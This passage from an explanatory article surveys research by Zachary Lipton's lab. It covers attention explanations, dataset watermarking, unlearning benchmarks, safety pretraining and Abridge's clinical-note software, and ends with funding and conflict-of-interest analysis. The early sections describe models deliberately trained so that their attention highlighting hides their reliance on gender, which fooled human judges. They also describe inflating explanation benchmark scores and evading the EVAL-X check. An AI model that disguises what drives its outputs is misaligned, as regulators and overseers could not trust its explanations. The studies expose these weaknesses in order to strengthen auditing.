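| Surgeon or physician | 95.0% | 97.2% | 13.9% | 97.2% | 0.01% |
| Gender | 72.8% | 100% | 80.8% | 99.9% | under 0.001% |
| Film review | 50.4% | 90.8% | 59.0% | 90.9% | under 0.01% |
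| Reference letter | 68.2% | 74.7% | 2.6% | 76.2% | under 0.1% |

The film reviews are the clearest case, because a model can only guess without the review. A model that gets 91% right must be using it, even though its attention weights make the review look unimportant. Simpler networks did worse on this task. The same penalty cut an LSTM's accuracy from 76.9% to 60.6%. The method also worked on problems with longer outputs, such as reversing a sequence of symbols. In English-to-German translation, it reduced the attention on the matching English words from 20.6% to 7%, with a small loss of quality.

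The models got around the penalty in at least two ways. An LSTM passes information between neighbouring words before it computes attention, so the words next to "she" can carry the same information. When the researchers set the attention on pronouns to zero after training, the LSTM still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time. A simpler model that couldn't pass information between words made the numbers representing the forbidden words much larger. A word's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by those numbers, so a word with a tiny weight can still affect the prediction if its numbers are large enough.

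To test whether this would fool people, Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students highlighted biographies and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students answered yes 66% of the time for the ordinary LSTM and never for the manipulated one, although it was just as accurate and used gender just as much. They rated the trustworthiness of its highlighting 2.67 out of 4, compared with 3 for the ordinary model's. Three people is a very small sample, but the result hardly depends on who was asked, because the manipulated model's highlighting included almost nothing about gender.

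The experiment shows that a company could mislead a regulator with attention weights, but not that the weights are useless when nobody has tampered with them. The ordinary LSTM put about half its attention on the gender words, and it was using those words.

### What an explanation is worth

If highlighting can mislead, researchers need a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. Popular methods disagree so much that looking at a few examples isn't enough. When LIME (which tests how a model's answers change as words are removed) and attention were each used to pick the most important 10% of words in film reviews, only 15% of their choices matched, compared with 10% for random picks.

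Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, proposed measuring how much an explanation helps someone predict the model. They call the model being explained the teacher. A second model, the student, learns to imitate the teacher's answers, including its mistakes. One copy of the student trains on the texts and the answers alone, while another also gets the explanations. Both then predict the teacher's answers on new texts without any explanations, and the explanation's worth is

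(agreement with the teacher after training with explanations) − (agreement after training without them)

Withholding the explanations during testing prevents cheating. A method could highlight the first words of a review for "positive" and the next few for "negative", and a student that saw the highlighting could always get the answer from it without learning anything about the teacher. When the researchers tried this, the student's agreement with the teacher fell from 91.5% to 82.8%.

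The same student, trained on 1,000 reviews, reached 93.9% with attention weights as explanations, 92.6% with integrated gradients, and 91.3% with LIME. Pruthi had shown a year earlier how easily attention can mislead, but nobody had trained this teacher to hide anything. Attention might have had an unfair advantage, because these students learned by matching their own attention to the highlighted words. It was still among the best three methods for an LSTM student that had no attention mechanism and instead learned to predict the highlighting as a second task.

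The results for people were much less encouraging. Thirty online workers studied 40 film reviews with the teacher model's answers and explanations, then guessed the model's answers on 20 more. They got 69% right after attention explanations, 68% after LIME and 75% after random highlighting. None of the differences was statistically significant, so although the measure ranks explanations by how much they help other models, it's still unclear whether the ranking holds for people.

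Others score an explanation by deleting the words it highlights. If those words matter, the model's confidence should drop, and the size of the drop is called comprehensiveness. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) found a way to inflate this score. Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. A review with its key words missing doesn't read like a normal review, so the researchers trained a detector to recognise such fragments. The model behaved as usual on whole reviews, but its confidence in its original answer fell close to zero on the fragments.

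On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or the highlighted words. Even random highlighting went from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that the best method scored without manipulation. Hsia and colleagues also got past EVAL-X, a set of scores that other researchers had designed to catch explanations that only encode the answer. They picked words that were common under the predicted label, without looking inside the model, and ten words per review were enough to escape detection. As with the reading benchmarks that Kaushik examined, a method could score well without the ability that people thought the score measured.

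### Proving that a dataset was used

Pruthi had moved to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore by August 2023, and leads a research group there. *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025), one of the group's projects with Maini, offers a statistical test for writers who suspect that a company has trained a model on their work. Researchers who worry that a model was trained on their benchmark can also use the test.

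Before publishing, the writer has a language model rephrase each text several times. Each version carries a different watermark, a slight preference for certain words that depends on a secret key. The writer publishes one version and keeps the others private. Later, the writer measures how surprising a suspect model finds each version. For text i, the difference is

dᵢ = surprise at the public version − average surprise at the private versions

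Because the keys were random, the differences should average near zero for a model that never trained on the public texts. If the average is clearly negative, the model has probably trained on them. A standard t-test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large.

The researchers added watermarked versions of four benchmarks to the training data of a model with a billion parameters. Each benchmark appeared once and made up less than 0.001% of the training text. The test detected all four, with p-values from 0.0000066 to 0.0007. It gave no false positives on the original model or on held-out questions from the same benchmarks.

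Rastogi and colleagues' method requires the probabilities a model assigns to each word, which companies don't always provide. The writer must also prepare the versions before publishing, so the method can't help with text that is already online.

### Unlearning invented authors

Someone might ask for their data to be removed from a model after a test like this succeeds, as might a private person who finds that a chatbot can answer questions about them. Retraining a large model without the data would cost far too much for one request. The cheaper alternative is unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. But checking whether unlearning worked requires knowing how a model that never saw the data would behave, and for a commercial chatbot no such model exists.

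Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *TOFU* by having GPT-4 create 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Maini, whose co-advisers were Lipton and Zico Kolter, led the paper jointly with Zhili Feng and Avi Schwarzschild. The first authors GPT-4 created were too alike, as most were born in the 1970s and wrote books with words like "whispers" and "echoes" in the titles. So the researchers specified each author's birthplace, genre, parents' jobs and other details themselves.

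They then trained two existing language models on all 4,000 questions. They picked 2, 10 or 20 authors for the models to forget (the forget set) and kept the rest as the retain set. Finally, they trained a fresh copy of each model on the retain set alone. This copy was never trained on the forgotten authors, so it shows what successful unlearning should look like.

To compare the two models, Maini and colleagues calculated a "truth ratio" for each question about a forgotten author:

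truth ratio = average probability of several false answers / probability of the true answer, reworded

If the author writes historical fiction, one false answer might be romance. A model that has learned the fact gives the true answer a much higher probability, so the ratio is well below 1, while a model that never learned it should give the answers about equal probability. The researchers then used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two models' distributions of ratios. They called the test's p-value "forget quality". A value below 0.05 means that the distributions differ significantly and the unlearning has failed.

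The test detects a difference when the gap exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n), where n is the number of questions. Forgetting two authors is the most lenient version of the task because it gives only 40 questions, so the test misses gaps of up to about 30 percentage points. Forgetting 20 authors gives 400 questions, and the test then detects gaps above about 10 points.

All four methods the researchers tried failed even on that version. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse, so the correct answers become less likely. Two others do the same while trying to preserve the model's behaviour on the retain set. The fourth trains the model to reply that it doesn't know. None scored above 0.05 for two authors, and doubling the amount of unlearning didn't help.

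When there were more authors to forget, some methods passed the test but broke the model. One model, asked about an author's plans, answered with a phrase that ended "running running running". A broken model can get a good forget quality score because it assigns equally low probabilities to true and false answers. TOFU therefore also scores how well the model answers questions about the retained authors, real authors and the wider world. In one typical run, performance fell most on the retained authors, less on real authors and only slightly on general facts.

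TOFU is easier than the real problem in some ways. The models learned about the authors in a short, late stage of training, while a real person's details are mixed into pretraining, the first and largest stage. TOFU also supplies all the text to be forgotten, which a company would have to find for itself.

Progress was quick on the easiest version of TOFU, in which a model has to forget two authors. By June 2024, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* had reported a forget quality of 0.99 on it. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models.

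### Testing the unlearning tests

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) tested whether such scores measure forgetting. Vineeth Dorna and Anmol Mekala, both at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, led the project, and Maini, Lipton and Kolter were co-authors.

They trained 30 models with the information to be forgotten and 30 without it, then checked whether each score could tell the two groups apart. They also ran two stress tests on unlearned models. One stored the model's numbers less precisely, which shouldn't bring back anything the model has really lost. The other retrained the model on the forgotten facts. If it learns them faster than a model that never had them, some trace probably remained.

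TOFU's truth ratio was the best of 12 scores at telling the groups apart, at 0.95 out of 1, but got only 0.43 on the relearning test. The best score overall was "extraction strength", which measures how little of an answer a model needs before it can complete the rest. Scores based on guessing whether a text was in the training data were good at telling the groups apart but did poorly in the stress tests, so a model that looks private by those scores may still not be private.

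Dorna and colleagues then compared eight unlearning methods using a combined score for forgetting, privacy and general usefulness. SimNPO came first with 0.53, just ahead of RMU with 0.52, while the model that had never seen the data scored 0.58. Gradient difference, one of the original TOFU methods, forgot the most but came last with 0.009. It suppressed the answers so heavily that the resulting model did not resemble one that had never learned them, which reveals that something was removed.

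The ranking changed a lot when the researchers combined the scores differently, so SimNPO's tiny lead means little. They also tested the scores using only one small model and TOFU's invented authors. The more lasting contribution of *OpenUnlearning* is probably its shared software, which includes nine methods and three benchmarks. Together with the more than 450 models the researchers released, it lets others test a new score before relying on it. TOFU's maintainers now direct users to that software.

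### Safety during pretraining

If unlearning is so hard, it may be better to control what a model learns in the first place. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues applied this idea to harmful content by changing the web text used for pretraining. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after pretraining. Sachin Goyal and Dylan Sam were equal first authors with Maini.

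They first rated the text for harm from 0 to 5. They had a language model add context to moderately harmful passages, for example by turning the caption of a photograph of a lynching into a parent's explanation to a child. They turned the worst passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into articles about why the request was wrong. They also inserted a warning marker throughout harmful text. When the trained model generates text, a program can discard the continuations most likely to lead to that marker.

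They tested models with 1.7 billion parameters by measuring how often each complied with harmful requests. After ordinary safety training, all the versions looked almost equally safe. The differences appeared when the researchers trained them a little more on harmless maths problems, as a customer might:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
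| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| Full method, with warning markers | 8.4% |

Surprisingly, filtering alone made things worse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model with no experience of harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. That may be right, but the experiment didn't test it. They also write that moral education helps a model "internalize principles", which is the kind of speculation that Lipton and Steinhardt had complained about in 2018. The experiment measured how often the model complied, and the reason for the result could be much more mundane. The evidence for using the markers early is stronger. When the researchers added them only after pretraining, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded.

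The models were tiny by the standards of 2026, so the percentages may not carry over to large ones. The paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests, but its test on 300 such requests found no increase. The models lost little performance on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) supports the general approach. It found that adding suitable synthetic text to pretraining improved a model's behaviour and worked well alongside later safety training.

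Maini has also received an award from OpenAI. He was a founding member of DatologyAI, a company that selects and prepares training data for other developers. His 2025 papers list both the company and Carnegie Mellon, which suggests he was still a doctoral student then. It is unclear whether he has since finished his doctorate.

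## Funding, and Lipton's work at Abridge

Companies, hospital groups, research centres and the US government have funded the ACMI Lab's work. The table lists the funders acknowledged in three papers, leaving out awards to individual co-authors other than Lipton. Garg led the first two, *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) and *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022). The third is *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024).

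| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Amazon, Salesforce, Facebook, Abridge | Amazon, Salesforce, Facebook, Abridge | Amazon, Abridge, Ford, JP Morgan Chase |
| Health organisations | UPMC | UPMC | UPMC, Highmark Health |
| Research centres | Center for Machine Learning and Health | The same, PwC Center, Block Center | The same three |
| US government | Air Force Research Laboratory | Defense Department | DARPA, Office of Naval Research, National Science Foundation, Defense Department |
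| Other | | | Mozilla |

In the first two papers, Lipton thanks most of these funders for supporting "ACMI Lab's research" on distribution shift. The lab therefore seems to have had its name by 2020, a little before the February 2021 podcast. The 2024 list doesn't separate Lipton's funders from his co-authors' funders, so some of the money may have gone to Michael Oberst at Johns Hopkins University.

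None of the papers gives an amount or specifies whether the funding was a gift or a contract for particular work. The federal awards have numbers, which usually include the fiscal year. If these do, the DARPA and Navy awards date from 2023.

Students also bring in their own funding. Garg held fellowships from Amazon and JP Morgan in 2022–23, then one from Bloomberg for up to three years. Maini received an OpenAI award for cybersecurity that paid for part of his research.

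Amazon both supported the lab and gave Garg a fellowship. It also hosted the 2022 internship in which he worked on RLSbench. RLSbench lists Lipton at both Carnegie Mellon and Amazon Web Services, but the only funding it acknowledges is Garg's two fellowships.

### From conversation to clinical note

Abridge was already supporting the lab in 2020, three years before Lipton took a job at the company. Its software listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note, which is known as ambient documentation. Shiv Rao, a practising cardiologist, co-founded Abridge in Pittsburgh in 2018. Lipton said in the Super Data Science Podcast episode *Generative AI for Medicine, with Prof. Zack Lipton* (2024) that Rao approached him around that time. Rao's idea was that doctors and patients usually say aloud most of what the doctor later has to write down.

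*Generating SOAP Notes from Doctor-Patient Conversations Using Modular Summarization Techniques* (Krishna, Khosla and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a model could write the whole note. A SOAP note has four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), what the doctor observes or measures (objective), the assessment and the plan. Abridge supplied transcripts of 6,862 real visits, mostly to cardiologists and family doctors, with names and other sensitive details removed. The average visit lasted about nine minutes and ran to 1,500 words. Trained workers had written a note for each visit, with up to 15 sections, and marked which remarks supported each sentence.

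Those marks made it possible to divide the job into three steps:

1. A classifier reads each remark together with the ones around it, and predicts which sections of the note it matters for. The same remark can matter for several sections.
2. A simple rule groups the chosen remarks within each section. Two remarks go together if no more than a set number of others separate them. If that number is two, remarks 10, 12 and 15 form one group, and remark 30 starts another.
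3. A language model called T5 receives one group and the name of the section, and writes one sentence.

In one example, a doctor tells a patient that amlodipine is good for high blood pressure, but that the patient's pressure is now a bit low, so they will cut the dose. From these remarks, T5 generated "reduce amlodipine to half a pill per day" for the prescriptions section and a statement that blood pressure was a bit low for the review of symptoms.

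Krishna and colleagues compared this with giving an older type of network the whole conversation and having it write the note in one step. They scored the notes with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a note shares with the human-written one. They also had people check the notes for 45 visits, sentence by sentence, and counted a sentence as usable if it was correct, coherent and not a repetition.

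| Method | ROUGE-1 | Sentences per note | Usable sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation at once, older network | 49.6 | 21.2 | 62.0% |
| Three steps, older network | 55.6 | 28.2 | 69.0% |
| Three steps, T5 | 57.5 | 28.4 | 74.7% |

The main gain is about 8 ROUGE points, but a note picked at random from another patient's visit scores 35, so much of any score comes from the standard phrasing of medical notes. The number of usable sentences per note, which rose from about 13 to about 21, is better evidence. Not all of this increase came from the three steps, because T5 had learned from far more text than the older network. The researchers couldn't test T5 without the steps because it needed too much memory to process a whole conversation.

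The weakest step was choosing the remarks. When the researchers gave T5 the remarks that people had marked, correctly grouped, ROUGE-1 rose to 66.5. Wrong choices also caused some of the worst errors. When the remarks had nothing to do with a section, the models sometimes invented details typical of it, such as that the patient didn't smoke or had received a flu shot. The model also wrote each sentence without seeing the others, which led to contradictions. One patient was asked about chest pain twice, once about the present and once about the moments before a fall, and the model wrote both that the patient had chest pain and that the patient didn't.

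Because a quarter of the sentences were unusable, a doctor would have had to check all of them. Krishna and colleagues intended doctors to do this, and argued that the marked remarks would make it easier. Abridge's product later had a similar feature. Lipton told the Super Data Science Podcast that a doctor could highlight any words in the draft, jump to the supporting part of the transcript and play the recording. "Nobody's worried that microphones hallucinate," he said. It isn't clear whether Abridge ever used the lab's three-step method, and by 2024 the company had its own language model.

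### Lipton's posts at the company

In February 2023, Abridge (2023) announced that Lipton was joining as its first chief scientific officer. Rao described him as "a long-time advisor and academic collaborator" whom he had met five years earlier. The company was still fairly small, with $27 million raised and about 2,000 clinicians as users. By March 2024 Lipton was also chief technology officer, which, according to Carnegie Mellon University, made him responsible for all product development as well as AI research.

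Abridge's valuation rose from $200 million in October 2023 to $5.3 billion in June 2025, according to SaaStr Annual's *$5.3B in 2 Years*, a listing for a conference talk by Lipton. Pennic (2026) reported in *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems* that more than 300 health systems were using its software by August 2026.

Abridge's own pages differ on whether Lipton co-founded the company. Abridge's *Barrchives Podcast* (2025) and *OpenAI Podcast* (2025), short announcements from June and October, both call him "CTO and Co-Founder". The 2023 announcement used "co-founder" for Rao but not for Lipton, who spoke of "years of working with this team on an advisory level". Companies sometimes give the title later to people who helped early on, and Abridge may have done so here. All the accounts are consistent with Lipton having been an early adviser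 who joined in 2023.

Lipton no longer runs technology at Abridge, which named San Oo, who had worked at Slack and Notion, as chief technology officer on 21 May 2026 (Abridge, 2026). A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that Lipton had moved to a science advisory role after receiving tenure at Carnegie Mellon. His university profile still listed his old title in July, and the biography on the lab's website still does.

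### Do medical language models know more medicine?

While Lipton was an executive at Abridge, he also worked on a study of medical language models. Developers often take a general model and continue its pretraining on medical text, then report that it has become better at medicine. The study, by Jeong and colleagues, compared seven medical language models, and two that also read images, with the exact general models they were built from. The tests were multiple-choice and other closed questions, many of them from medical exams.

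The researchers suspected that earlier comparisons had been unfair. A model's score depends a lot on how the question is laid out and which worked examples come before it, and the best choice for one model is rarely the best for another. So they tried up to 110 combinations for each model and kept the one that did best on practice questions. They then resampled the test questions 10,000 times to see whether each difference could be due to chance.

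With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical language models were significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons, significantly worse in 38.2% and not significantly different in 49.8%. Neither image-reading model improved significantly overall. BioMistral was the only medical model that won more often than it lost both with and without worked examples, and its absolute scores were low.

The results depended heavily on the method of comparison. Without worked examples, the medical language models won 9.4% of the fair comparisons. They won 70.5% when the researchers chose the prompt layout to suit them and ignored chance. The second figure is weaker evidence than it may seem, because exact ties are rare and two equally good models would each win about half the time.

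The finding that medical models were often worse is less certain. When the researchers forced every model to answer with one of the listed letters, the share of significant losses fell from 38.2% to 14.7%, while the share of wins hardly changed, at 11.2%. Many of the losses were therefore probably due to the medical model failing to give its answer in the required form, rather than to weaker medical knowledge.

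The study covers exam-style questions, not the note-writing that Abridge sells. It mostly concerns models trained further on public sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers that general models have often already seen. It doesn't show that private recordings of medical visits would be equally useless for training.

Lipton and Oberst both listed Abridge as an affiliation, and Abridge was among the study's funders. A result that makes public medical text look less valuable could benefit a company with a large private collection. There is no sign that this interest influenced the study, and the researchers published their code so that others can check their work.

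### The lab before and after 2023

If the job at Abridge had taken Lipton away from research, one might expect fewer papers. An online bibliography of his work shows the reverse, at least at first:

| Year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 18 | 25 | 18 | 30 | 33 | 8 |

These numbers are rough because they include preprints and some studies appear twice, including the one on medical models. Work on many of the 2023 papers, including RLSbench, also began before he took the job, though that explains less of the 2024 figure. The drop in 2025 may not be real, because the latest entry is from August and such bibliographies are often slow to add papers. The ACMI Lab website is even less reliable, since it lists only three papers from 2024.

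The topics did change. No title from 2022 mentions language models, but eight of the 33 from 2024 do. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and much of the field changed direction at the same time, so this shift can't be credited to Abridge. The lab did not obviously turn towards medicine either. Five titles from 2020 are plainly medical, compared with two from 2024, both about medical models. The company's interests are easier to see in three 2024 papers about factual errors in machine-written text, mostly summaries, though Krishna and colleagues were already studying such errors in 2020.

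Students kept working with Lipton and finishing their degrees. Garg completed his doctorate in 2024 and by that November also listed Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, as an affiliation. Emily Byun, a doctoral student whom Garg began mentoring in 2023, published a paper with Lipton in 2024. Lipton was still teaching in autumn 2023, after he joined Abridge. It is unclear whether he took leave or taught less after that.

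None of this measures how much time students got with Lipton. Co-advising makes that especially hard to judge from outside, because a student can publish steadily while one adviser is mostly absent.

When the host of the Super Data Science Podcast asked Lipton about his academic work, he returned to the idea of misframed problems and said less about how he divides his time. The real goal might be to relieve burnt-out doctors, but a paper may only ask for a model that turns transcripts into notes and gets a good ROUGE score on a fixed test set. His own 2020 paper is close to this description, although people also checked the notes. He said he had always wanted to bring research closer to real problems, and that scientists at a company should deal with customers' complaints themselves instead of leaving them to product managers.

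### What each side gets

Abridge's clearest benefit to the lab is data. Few university groups could collect thousands of medical conversations and pay trained people to write a note for each. In the Krishna project, Abridge's workers wrote the notes and judged the results, while the Center for Machine Learning and Health paid for the research.

A company can also test things that a lab can't. Lipton said that Abridge had clinicians compare notes from the old and new versions of its system before each major change. An ordinary statistical test run after every vote will eventually show a winner by chance, so the company used a method that allows for repeated testing. It then released the new version to a small group of experienced users before everyone else. These steps are a practical response to distribution shift, because doctors change how they use the software and new drug names keep appearing.

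Students may also benefit from industry internships. Garg's internships at Google and Amazon each led to a published paper and an invitation to return. It is hard to say how many of the lab's students Abridge has employed.

The medical conversations were too sensitive for Krishna and colleagues to share, so other researchers can't repeat the main experiment. Krishna's team partly made up for this by also testing their method on a public collection of business meetings, where its best version beat the one-step approach by about 11 ROUGE points.

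There is also a conflict of interest, because academic work helps sell the product. Abridge advertised its peer-reviewed papers when it hired Lipton. He told the podcast that hospitals trusted the company partly because they were dealing with "a research academic" and a practising cardiologist, not "a couple of Silicon Valley guys". A professor in that position has a reason to avoid publishing results that would embarrass the company. When a paper lists the affiliation, as Jeong and colleagues' paper did, readers can take the conflict into account, but they can't do so for studies that nobody started.

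The most obvious drawback of Lipton's work at Abridge is the time it took. He spent about two years or more running both the science and the technology of a fast-growing company while directing a lab with many students. His move to an advisory role should ease that problem. The conflict of interest will remain if he still owns shares, which seems likely because the company has called him a co-founder.
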